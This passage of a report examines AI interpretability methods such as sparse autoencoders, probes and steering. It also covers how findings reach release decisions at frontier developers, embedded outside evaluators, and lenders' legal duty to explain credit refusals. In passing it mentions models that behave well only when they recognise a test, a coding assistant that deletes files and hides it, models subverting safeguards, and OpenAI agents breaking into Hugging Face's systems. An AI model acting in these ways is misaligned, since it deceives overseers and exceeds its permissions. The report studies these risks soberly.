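Here f is a much longer list, of 16,384 components, and ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h. The W terms are tables of weights and the b terms are lists of constants, all learned in training. ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so each component is either off or on with some strength. In its standard form, training makes this loss as small as possible:

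loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active components, weighted by λ (Basu and colleagues used 0.005). For example, a perfect rewriting of an activation that uses components with a total strength of 40 has a loss of 0.20. Another that uses a total strength of 10 and leaves a squared error of 0.10 has a loss of 0.15. Training therefore favours the second, which is less accurate but has a shorter list of components. The hope is that a shorter list is easier to label.

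Neither term measures whether a component is meaningful to humans or whether the model uses it. Researchers add the labels afterwards by collecting the passages on which a component fires most strongly and describing what they have in common. A good label shows that the component responds to that kind of text in that collection, but the component may not fire on all such text, and other components may carry the same information.

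An accurate label for a component doesn't show that the model relies on it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues identified components that fired on medical text, and these responded to the patient's story in much the same way in both formats. But they were inactive when the model chose its letter, and their direct contribution to the choice was zero. In both Gemma models, components tied mainly to the wording of the multiple-choice instructions accounted for over 91 percent of the direct contribution. (The calculation leaves out indirect routes, through which medical information could still have reached the answer.) The medical components' response to the patient's story is therefore not good evidence that the model was weighing the symptoms as it answered.

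Labels also cover only what the SAE reconstructs. The SAEs that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used had a reconstruction error of about 14 percent for the Gemma models and 34 percent for a Qwen model, and a fault could lie in the part they missed. The randomisation check that Adebayo and colleagues applied to saliency maps would be useful here too. If an SAE trained on a network with random weights yields equally convincing labels, the labels reflect patterns in the text rather than what the model learned.

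### Competing with simpler methods

In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported a test that made many researchers doubt SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared SAEs with an ordinary linear probe for detecting users with harmful intent on Gemma 2 9B, another small open model. To make the task hard, they included harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and alarming requests that were harmless because the user only asked how many words the text contained. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

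They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. A probe on a single SAE component couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 components fitted it well and did well on similar examples, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite, since a detector built from a few meaningful components should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. When they trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its AUROC on unfamiliar examples fell by 0.04 to 0.05, because the reconstruction had lost some of the information the detector needed.

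The team could not tell whether harmful intent is too fuzzy to be a simple combination of concepts, or whether their SAEs had failed to learn the right ones. They cut back their basic research on SAEs, citing this result and several others. One of the others came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which compared SAE probes with simpler classifiers on many datasets and found that the SAE probes seldom did better. The two papers share two authors, so they aren't fully independent. Smith and colleagues also mention an exception: a team at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting the misuse of biology.

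SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. Early on, the team looked at the components that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, and one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. A linear probe would presumably have learned the same shortcut, but without a label to reveal it. The team corrected the data, which also improved the probe that went on to beat the SAE. The fault was in a dataset, not a model, but it closely resembles the case of the X-ray models that learned to recognise a hospital's markers. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also expose such patterns.

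The evidence on steering supports the same conclusion. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares ways of pushing a model's text towards a chosen concept. Konrad and colleagues cite its result that prompting and fine-tuning both outperformed SAE methods. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford commentary on the field, uses the result to illustrate a broader complaint that advanced interpretability methods often do no better than simple data analysis. The benchmark is less relevant to the use of steering as an experiment. An auditor who wants to know whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test can't find out by telling it that the situation is real.

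### Fifty-three points between detection and action

Basu and colleagues tested whether researchers who can tell from a model's internals that it is about to miss an emergency can also correct it. They used 400 short patient messages and case notes, 144 of which physicians had judged to contain a hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144 (45.1 percent) in its answers, while a probe trained on its activations reached an AUROC of 0.982. Konrad and colleagues cite the difference, 53 percentage points.

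AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases, while 45.1 percent is the share of hazards the model flagged, so accuracy gives a fairer comparison. At the best layer, the probe classified 96.3 percent of cases correctly, 26 points more than the model, which was right in 281 of 400 cases (70.3 percent) according to the published counts. The original scoring was also too strict, because it searched the answers for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed third-person advice, such as to contact the patient's provider. With better scoring, the model flagged 72.9 percent of the hazards, and the gap in the original comparison fell from 53 points to 25.

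There is also reason to doubt that the probe was measuring what the model knew. Half the cases were vignettes written by a physician, and 132 of those 200 contained a hazard. The other half were real patient messages, and only 12 of those did. A probe that could only tell the two sources apart would have an AUROC of about 0.83 on the combined set. The probe reached 0.964 even at the model's first layer, before much processing, so it may have gotten most of the answer from the wording of the messages. Some of the gap is probably real, since the model missed 39 hazards even with the better scoring. But the probe results are not enough to show that the model knew about the hazards and failed to act.

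The attempts at correction are more informative than the gap. Basu and colleagues raised the 20 SAE components most associated with hazards to the level they had in cases that the model got right. This corrected none of the 79 missed hazards and spoiled none of the 65 correct detections. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The SAE may also have been poor. It was trained on only 400 cases and left an average of 1,455 components active per token, although the method is meant to leave few active. Shifting the activations along the average difference between detected and missed hazards worked best, correcting 19 of the 79 misses and spoiling 4 of the 65 detections at high strength. In a second model, designed around named medical concepts, changing the relevant concepts corrected 17 misses and spoiled 25 detections, no better than changing random ones.

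So a model can contain usable information about a hazard even when these methods can't use it to improve the model's answer. Basu and colleagues propose leaving the model unchanged and using the probe to send doubtful cases to a person. This requires much less from interpretability than repairing the model does.

### A terabyte and a paragraph

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, writing in AI Frontiers, argue that these methods are limited in principle. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If someone could compress the model's behaviour that far, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same job, and they have not managed to. An explanation short enough to use must therefore leave out nearly everything, and the omissions will mostly be unusual cases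 that no simple rule covers. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that these cases are often the dangerous ones. They would instead study broad patterns of activation, much as meteorologists study weather systems rather than molecules.

In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, researchers needed months to find a group of neurons involved in one specific task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those neurons accounted for less of the model's performance.

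The argument is strong against anyone who hopes to understand a whole frontier model at once, but much weaker against someone with a narrow question. A probe for harmful intent summarises almost nothing about Gemma 2 9B, yet it detected harmful intent nearly perfectly. Reason codes don't summarise a credit model either, and the two Shapley values in the loan example did not show the interaction between the variables. The patterns that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying can also be read with probes and changed by steering, so their alternative is a kind of interpretability by this report's definition. Their point about unusual cases still holds, because a probe learns what to detect from its training examples, and those won't include a rare fault that nobody thought of.

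*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenges the premise that neural networks are tangled inside. The best-known evidence for that premise was a neuron in an old image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that the neuron detects a V shape. It also fires for fox faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face. He says that what looks like a jumble in a language model is often one idea that has branched, as with a neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

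His figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90 percent of the poles have one main function, around 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters and says that neurons in bigger models have narrower functions that are easier to recognise. If that holds up, larger models would be easier to interpret, contrary to what most people have assumed.

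The essay is a working hypothesis, and Goodfire, which sells interpretability, has yet to publish the technical paper behind it. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of the examples still look mixed to him. Hindustan Times reports his deeper worry that nobody can guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

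The loan example has the same problem on a small scale, since 0.10 of the risk came from neither variable alone. With 30 variables, there are 435 pairs to check for such effects. GPT-2 XL, a small model by today's standards, has 307,200 neurons and so about 47 billion pairs, not counting groups of three. If Cammarata is right, a language model would come to resemble a tabular model with millions of named columns. That would be a remarkable advance, but researchers would still have to find out how the columns interact.

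His claim also does little to weaken the compression argument. A catalogue of a million neurons with ten words for each would be ten million words long, or about a hundred novels. Nobody could keep that in mind, but nobody needs to if software can search it, which is why the difficulty that scale adds now depends so much on AI agents.

### Handing the reading to AI agents

At ten minutes per neuron, one person would need about 25 years of full-time work to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Cammarata helped to launch OpenAI's attempt to automate this in 2023, which interpreted 1.7 percent of the neurons. Using current AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. GPT-2 XL didn't change in the meantime, so part of the earlier pessimism must have been due to the tools. But the standard also changed. Zvi Mowshowitz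 warns in his newsletter that the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent that excited people online is not a like-for-like comparison, and the 90 percent figure is for a different model.

Labels that are easy to produce still take time to read. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of SAE activations, many of them about syntax or other things irrelevant to safety. One remedy is to average the model's activations over a whole turn before training the SAE. If a reply has 500 tokens and each token activates 100 components, the usual method gives 50,000 activations to read and the averaged method gives 100.

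This saving makes it harder to tell turns apart. An AI judge shown only the active components picked the right turn out of ten 74 percent of the time with the averaged version and 95 percent with the usual one. Yet the judge preferred the averaged version as a description of the turn in 77 percent of comparisons. In one example, a model answered a number puzzle incorrectly. The strongest components of the usual SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged component concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. An auditor would much rather read the second. These are early results on a small model, as Anthropic acknowledges.

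Automated labels also need checking. Usually, one AI model writes a description of a component, and then a model uses the description to predict how strongly the component will respond to new passages. More accurate predictions earn a higher score. Smith and colleagues show how an average of these scores can mislead. An SAE could have thousands of components that each respond to one particular pair of words, while a handful of unreadable components do all the important computation. The thousands would score very well and raise the average, but nobody would have learned how the model works. Smith and colleagues recommend giving more weight to components that respond often.

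Errors that matter little in a credit model also add up in a large catalogue. A lender can have an employee check thirty variable names in an afternoon. If agents label a million neurons and get one percent wrong, ten thousand labels are wrong and the developer doesn't know which. More agents can look for the errors, but agents built on similar models may make similar mistakes. Automation has made interpretations much easier to produce but has done less to make them easier to verify, and a developer deciding whether to delay a release needs to know that they are right.

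### Which way scale moves the forecast

Feature attribution suffers most from the move to very large models. It worked best where each input was a named quantity, such as income or blood pressure, but a language model's inputs are words whose meaning depends on the words around them. Heat maps over pixels did little for clinicians, and I see no reason to expect heat maps over words to explain a frontier model any better. If anything, the record in credit and medicine overstates how useful feature attribution will be here.

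A probe needs labelled examples of one property, but it doesn't need names for anything inside the model, and the work hardly grows with the number of neurons. We can learn little about probes from the disappointing results for explanations in medicine, because a probe is more like a blood test. It gives a score, and its user can measure how often that score is right. The evidence for probes is best for faults that somebody can already describe. It comes from models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, which are small next to frontier models, although I know of no obvious reason why probes should get worse with size.

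Scale somewhat lowers the forecast for SAEs. They lose information, their labels need checking, and simpler methods have usually matched or beaten them on tasks with a clear score. They are still somewhat useful for noticing things nobody thought to look for, such as the question marks. The evidence is weakest for using steering to repair a model, at least when researchers apply it to a trained model as it runs.

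Reading individual neurons is the hardest method to judge. Cammarata's audit is a serious reason to doubt that it gets harder as models grow, which was the sensible forecast a year ago. I would change my view only a little until outsiders have checked the technical paper. A convincing test would fix the neuron labels in advance, give them to people or agents who have never seen the model, and ask them to predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations. Their predictions would have to beat those of a second group that had seen only the model's past behaviour.

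## Who reads the explanation, and can that person act on it?

A reliable probe score has little value if the person who reads it can't act on it. The trials with clinicians and most of the pooled experiments studied people who decide single cases, such as a diagnosis, a hotel review or the name of a bird. The readers of frontier interpretability work for the company that trains and releases the model, and their findings concern the model as a whole. Closer precedents are engineers who debug a model and bank employees who check a model that colleagues built. Far fewer researchers have studied those readers, and their results are mixed.

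### The readers and their powers

| Reader | What the reader usually gets | What the reader can change |
|---|---|---|
| Credit applicant | A few reason codes | Her credit file, her finances, her next application |
| Underwriter | A score and its main factors | One loan, if the lender allows overrides |
| Bank's model validator | The model, its data and its documentation | Whether and how the bank uses the model |
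| Bank examiner | The bank's files, including the validator's reports | The bank's practices, by order if necessary |
| Clinician | A prediction, sometimes with a heat map | One patient's diagnosis or treatment |
| Hospital purchaser | The seller's accuracy figures, perhaps a local trial | Whether the hospital uses the product |
| Device regulator | The manufacturer's submission | Whether anyone may sell the product |
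| Interpretability team | Activations, probe scores, component labels | The next experiment, and what the assessors hear |
| Alignment assessors | Those findings, plus tests of behaviour | The written assessment |
| Executives who approve release | A summary of the assessment | Training, release and restrictions |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the developer's terms allow | What the public knows |

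In credit and medicine, researchers designed most explanations for people who have little power over the model. An applicant can't edit the scoring system and a radiologist can't retrain the detector. The people who can remove a model from use mostly read other things, such as accuracy figures, and even that evidence can be limited. Konrad and colleagues cite a scoping review of documents for AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved. Only 9.0 percent of the documents contained a prospective study of how the device performed after it went on sale.

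Suppose a lender refuses 80,000 applicants a year, and a faulty variable causes 1,600 of the refusals. If one in 20 of the wronged applicants disputes the decision and half of those succeed, reason codes lead to 40 corrections. A validator who finds the variable corrects all 1,600 and prevents the same errors next year. Even if validators caught such a fault only one time in ten, they would correct 160 refusals a year on average, four times as many as the disputes would. But a validator who misreads a chart and removes a good variable changes every applicant's score.

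The disappointing results with clinicians are weaker evidence about frontier interpretability than they first seem, because an auditor can spend a week on one suspicious pattern and may need only a single correct finding. A heat map has to improve a doctor's judgement again and again, in the minute or so she has for each patient.

### Engineers who debug models

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), by Umang Bhatt, Alice Xiang and colleagues, examines who used explanations in practice, based on interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Some were data scientists who didn't yet use explanation tools and described what their organisations needed, while others described tools already in use. Most of the deployed explanations went to machine learning engineers, who used them to debug the model, and few reached the people affected by the model's decisions.

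Bhatt and colleagues saw this as a gap between practice and the goal of transparency. It is more encouraging for a forecast about frontier models, because the closest precedent, engineers using explanations, was already the most common use of XAI in 2020. An engineer can also make do with a rougher explanation than an applicant can. If a chart suggests that a model relies on the wrong variable, she can remove the variable, retrain the model and see what happens. The interviews show that engineers used explanations, but not how often an explanation helped anyone find a fault that ordinary testing would have missed.

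In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues tested how well data scientists understood SHAP and generalised additive models, a readable kind of model that draws one curve for each variable and adds up the results. They watched 11 data scientists use these tools on a dataset with planted faults of the kind that turn up in real data. For one fault, the researchers filled in missing ages for some high earners with the average age, 38. The model therefore treated being exactly 38 as a sign of a high income, and the chart for age showed a sudden jump there.

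The team then surveyed 197 data scientists. Participants tended to trust the tools too much and misuse them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The researchers, including Rich Caruana from the pneumonia case, had no obvious reason to want this result, since some of them had helped build one of the two tools.

This kind of misreading is easy to make because people can find a plausible explanation for almost any pattern. Someone who sees the jump at 38 could decide that people reach their best-paid years around then, which sounds like expert knowledge, and stop investigating.

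In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues asked people to judge animal classifiers, some of them defective, with the help of feature attributions. This is one of the few experiments in which participants made something like a decision about the system. They failed to identify the defective models from the attributions and relied mainly on whether the predictions were right, even though the researchers found that several of the attribution methods could show when a model was relying on the background of the picture.

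In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists and gave others conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The practitioners mostly resolved the conflict with rules of thumb, such as preferring a method they already knew. A bank validator faces the same choice when two tools rank the factors behind a prediction differently, and whoever checks her work later may not learn that the tools disagreed and she had to choose.

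Interpretability researchers should have an advantage over these readers because they often built the tool they are using, so they know where it fails, and they can test an interpretation by steering the model. But specialists make the same kind of mistake, as they did with the "God" component and the neuron in BERT. A fair test would give interpretability researchers a mixture of sound and faulty models and count both the faults they find and their false alarms. Auditing games, in which one team hides a fault in a language model and another looks for it, come close to this.

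The precedent of engineers using explanations to debug models is therefore reason to expect only somewhat more value from frontier model interpretability. These engineers can change the model, but they may still misread the explanation.

### From a finding to a release

An interpretability team is close to the decision about a model but doesn't make it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the steps in between. Testing starts during training, on successive snapshots of the model, including a version with no safeguards. Early signs of strong abilities led the company, for the first time, to hold a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely, to get some assurance that it wouldn't damage the company's own systems.

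The main assessment covers chemical and biological weapons, autonomy, hacking and alignment. The alignment assessment includes studies of the model's internals, automated audits of its behaviour and reports from staff who had tried it. Outside groups, including government organisations, run their own tests, and Anthropic uses the results in its overall judgement of the risk.

That judgement follows the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic wrote for itself. The third version commits the company to publishing regular Risk Reports. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the last report, it must also publicly discuss what the new model changes. The company then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, for example by compressing two years of AI progress into one. Under the second version, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy made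 the final decision on such questions.

The card's account of this decision gives no interpretability result that would stop a release. Anthropic also states that its policy did not require the best-known restriction, keeping Mythos Preview from general sale. To stop a release, a finding about the model's internals has to persuade the assessors, be included in a document of more than 240 pages, and outweigh everything else in it when the executives decide. It also has to arrive in time. The team can get results from a probe it prepared earlier within a 24-hour review, but it can't complete the kind of study that took months on Chinchilla.

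Konrad and colleagues want the last steps to depend less on persuasion. Before anyone puts a model to a particular use, its developer or user would have to publish the findings that would lead to restriction or withdrawal, name the person who decides, and record how long action takes. The use would not be authorised if this or any of five other safeguards, including monitoring and a route of appeal, were missing.

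Writing such a trigger for interpretability would be hard at present, because executives have no established standard for how much unstated test recognition is too much. A bank validator has an easier job because she can compare predicted defaults with actual ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a later system card, describes even the better-established thresholds as "a function of vibes". In his account, Anthropic gathers data, the numbers rise, and the company decides whether they have risen far enough. He adds that this produces good decisions most of the time.

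### The inspector also sells the model

In 2011, American bank supervisors issued guidance that called for people who had not built a model, and had no stake in its approval, to validate it. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, inspects its own model, decides whether to release it, and earns the revenue if it does. So the bank validator is the right precedent for how closely the reader can examine the model, but a poor one for how free the reader is to reach an unfavorable conclusion.

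A developer's incentive to act on an explanation depends on the finding. If interpretability reveals that a coding assistant sometimes deletes files and hides it, the developer has a strong incentive to fix the fault, because its customers would otherwise leave. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills, makes this argument in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, where he calls rogue models an actual business risk. The incentive is weaker when the remedy is a long delay and the evidence is ambiguous, or when the harm would mostly fall on people who aren't customers. Interpretability evidence is nearly always ambiguous, so findings that give developers only a weak incentive could be common.

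METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Anthropic reached different conclusions from much the same evidence, which concerned the pace of AI research at Anthropic rather than the internals of a model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also found that the public version of Anthropic's report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. At the time, Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest stock offering ever.

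None of this shows that the offering influenced Anthropic's judgement. Honest people can disagree about a vague threshold, and METR described considerable uncertainty. A few days later, Anthropic published a system card for its next model and again decided not to trigger a threshold for automated research, which Mowshowitz disputes. In both cases, the company made the final decision about its own threshold.

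Outsiders also find it hard to check the disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

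Both of his reasons would apply to much interpretability evidence. A detailed account of how a model's internals produce a skill could help a competitor, and one of how a safeguard fails could help an attacker.

### What outside evaluators may see and stop

Outside testing used to come late in a model's development. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent evaluations of early versions before deployment since GPT-4. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a nearly finished model isn't enough. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before its release, and a model may behave well because it recognises the test. Apollo notes that late testing could not have caught the incident in which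 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, because it arose much earlier in development.

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six-member team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted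 content.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers described by CNA. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews chemical and biological risks, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish.

Excluding architecture limits the interpretability work an outsider can do. An outsider could still train probes if Anthropic supplied the activations, but tracing how one part of a model affects another requires knowing how the parts connect. METR could therefore check an interpretation by Anthropic's researchers more easily than it could look for an explanation they had missed.

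OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, each for a narrower task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI will choose which employees the team may speak to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. Apollo can't publish what it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may withhold or redact evidence to protect intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

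Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, and can work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can't publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI decides on any request for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.

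None of these published terms gives an evaluator the power to stop a training run or a release. The Transluce agreement comes closest, because it sends the complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In 2024 OpenAI said that this committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. An outside evaluator's findings can therefore reach people with authority over the release without first passing through the managers who want to launch the model, though the committee might not act on them.

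Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is useful for understanding METR's access but misleading about its power, because a bank examiner can demand changes and the bank can't remove him. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, also quoted by Global Security Mag, objects that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with decades of established procedure behind them. He expects METR's six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

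Gyges (2026) made a harsher case in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* a month before the terms appeared. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts people from the labs. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR can publish without permission and refuses payment, which weakens the objection somewhat, although KSL notes that the companies give it access and computing credits. Anthropic could still revoke METR's authority, because the arrangement is voluntary.

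Accenture has stronger commercial ties to the lab it evaluates. Anthropic pays the consultancy to evaluate its models, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

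Of OpenAI's four assessors, only Goodfire, an interpretability company, has the stated task of analysing model internals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of the work, which covers monitoring training runs, debugging and alignment. The main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work, and he relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

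This is close to what Bhatt and colleagues found in 2020, that specialists read explanations so that engineers can fix a model. Working closely with engineers helps with debugging, since Goodfire's researchers can take a suspected problem to the people who run the training and see whether a change fixes it. The arrangement is much less suited to telling the public that a model shouldn't be released. The assessors whose main job is to report to the public will work mostly from chains of thought, training records and their own tests of the models.

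## What does a legal duty to explain change?

METR's team works inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. An American lender must send its explanations even when it finds them costly or embarrassing. Lenders therefore produce explanations all the time, while work like METR's happens when somebody thinks it worthwhile, and this difference can distort a comparison of the two records in both directions.

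### From a score to a refusal letter

Regulation B, the CFPB's rule for carrying out the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants who are refused credit to the lender's reasons. Its section on refusals, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, requires those reasons to be specific. A lender can't say only that the applicant missed the passing score or didn't meet its internal standards. A separate law requires the lender to disclose the factors that lowered the applicant's credit score, but listing those isn't enough either.

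The duty applies to decisions made by people as well as by software. If a loan officer decides, the reasons must come from the parts of the file she reviewed. If a lender scores applicants first and an officer then refuses a borderline one, the letter must include reasons from both stages. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give their reasons orally.

With a traditional scorecard, a lender can find the reasons by subtraction. The scorecard adds up points, so the total is

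f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

where gᵢ(xᵢ) is the number of points for variable i. Revealing variable i changes the total by the same amount whichever variables came before it, so its Shapley value is simply

φᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) − (average points for variable i in the comparison group)

If the lender compares the refused applicant from the first section with all applicants, her Shapley values are −10 for bank references and −18 for occupation, the same shortfalls the lender ranked there. Comparing her with people who barely passed gives the other ranking that the CFPB accepts. For scorecards, SHAP gives lenders the same answers they already had. The CFPB also accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to either ranking, but doesn't say how a lender should test for similarity when its model does more than add up points.

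A more complex model leaves the lender with more choices about which reasons to give. Suppose the model puts an applicant's default risk at 0.31, and the average for approved applicants is 0.12. SHAP divides the gap of 0.19 into 0.06 for card utilisation, 0.05 for late payments, 0.04 for cards at their limit, 0.03 for a short credit history and 0.01 for recent inquiries. If the lender lists the four largest, the letter omits the inquiries, but if it first combines the two card reasons into one worth 0.10, the inquiries become the fourth reason. The CFPB thinks that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, so lenders usually have to leave some out.

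A lender can also avoid having to explain a language model by using it to read documents and passing the results to a scorecard. Suppose the model misreads monthly pay of $5,200 as $2,500, and the refusal letter gives insufficient income as the main reason. That reason is accurate, because the scorecard used the $2,500 figure. The applicant knows what she earns, so she can spot the mistake without knowing anything about the language model, but only because the mistake ended up in a named variable.

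The CFPB applied the rule to complex models in two circulars. In 2022, it stated that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by saying its model is too complex to understand. It also warned that explanation methods applied after training only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. In 2023, it stated that lenders may not pick the nearest reason on the sample form if that reason doesn't accurately describe the real one.

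Whether a circular is still in effect is a poor guide to a lender's legal duties, because an agency can withdraw circulars easily. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025. Regulation B and its official commentary require lenders to give specific reasons that describe the factors actually scored. New leadership at the agency could stop enforcing these requirements, but it would have to amend the rule to remove them.

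The duty may have its largest effect on which models lenders choose. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei calls opacity a legal barrier to using AI in mortgage assessments, because the law requires lenders to explain those decisions. He has an interest in this argument, since he hopes interpretability will give Anthropic a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations. The barrier also isn't absolute, because lenders use fairly complex models with tools such as SHAP. But a lender might still reject a language model because it couldn't honestly explain the model's decisions in a letter to applicants, much as it might drop "age of automobile" from its scorecard.

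### What bank examiners asked for until April 2026

Banks also had to be able to justify their models to their supervisors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks relied on risk models that underestimated how much losses would coincide under stress, and few people inside the banks challenged the models. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7 to that failure.

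The guidance divided model validation into three core parts, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the old and new texts, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Validators checked whether the model's design made sense (its "conceptual soundness"), compared its predictions with what happened, and kept monitoring it in use. The guidance also covered how often staff overrode the model, whether its code worked as intended, and how it compared with alternatives. It set out duties for boards, senior managers and internal auditors.

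The check on conceptual soundness is the closest banking comes to looking inside a model. A validator can read every variable in a scorecard, along with its points, and check whether it moves the score in a sensible direction. In the same way, doctors caught the rule that treated asthma as a good sign in pneumonia patients. A language model has no such list, so a validator would have to rely on its outputs or use interpretability tools.

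On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026), its covering letter to examiners, describes the new version as risk-based and tailored to each bank. The regulators now consider the guidance most relevant to banks with assets over $30 billion, up from at least $1 billion. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin from the regulator of national banks, states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors won't criticise a bank for not complying with it. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use them.

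A bank that refuses a loan with the help of a language model must still give the applicant specific and accurate reasons, because Regulation B applies whatever technology the bank uses. But its supervisors' current model guidance doesn't cover how to check that model.

In practice, banks may have less freedom than the text suggests. The opinion piece in American Banker argues that examiners will still ask how a bank tests its AI and who challenges the results. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, although regulators had called it guidance. Orrick points out that a footnote in the new text preserves regulators' power to act on unsafe practices caused by poor model management.

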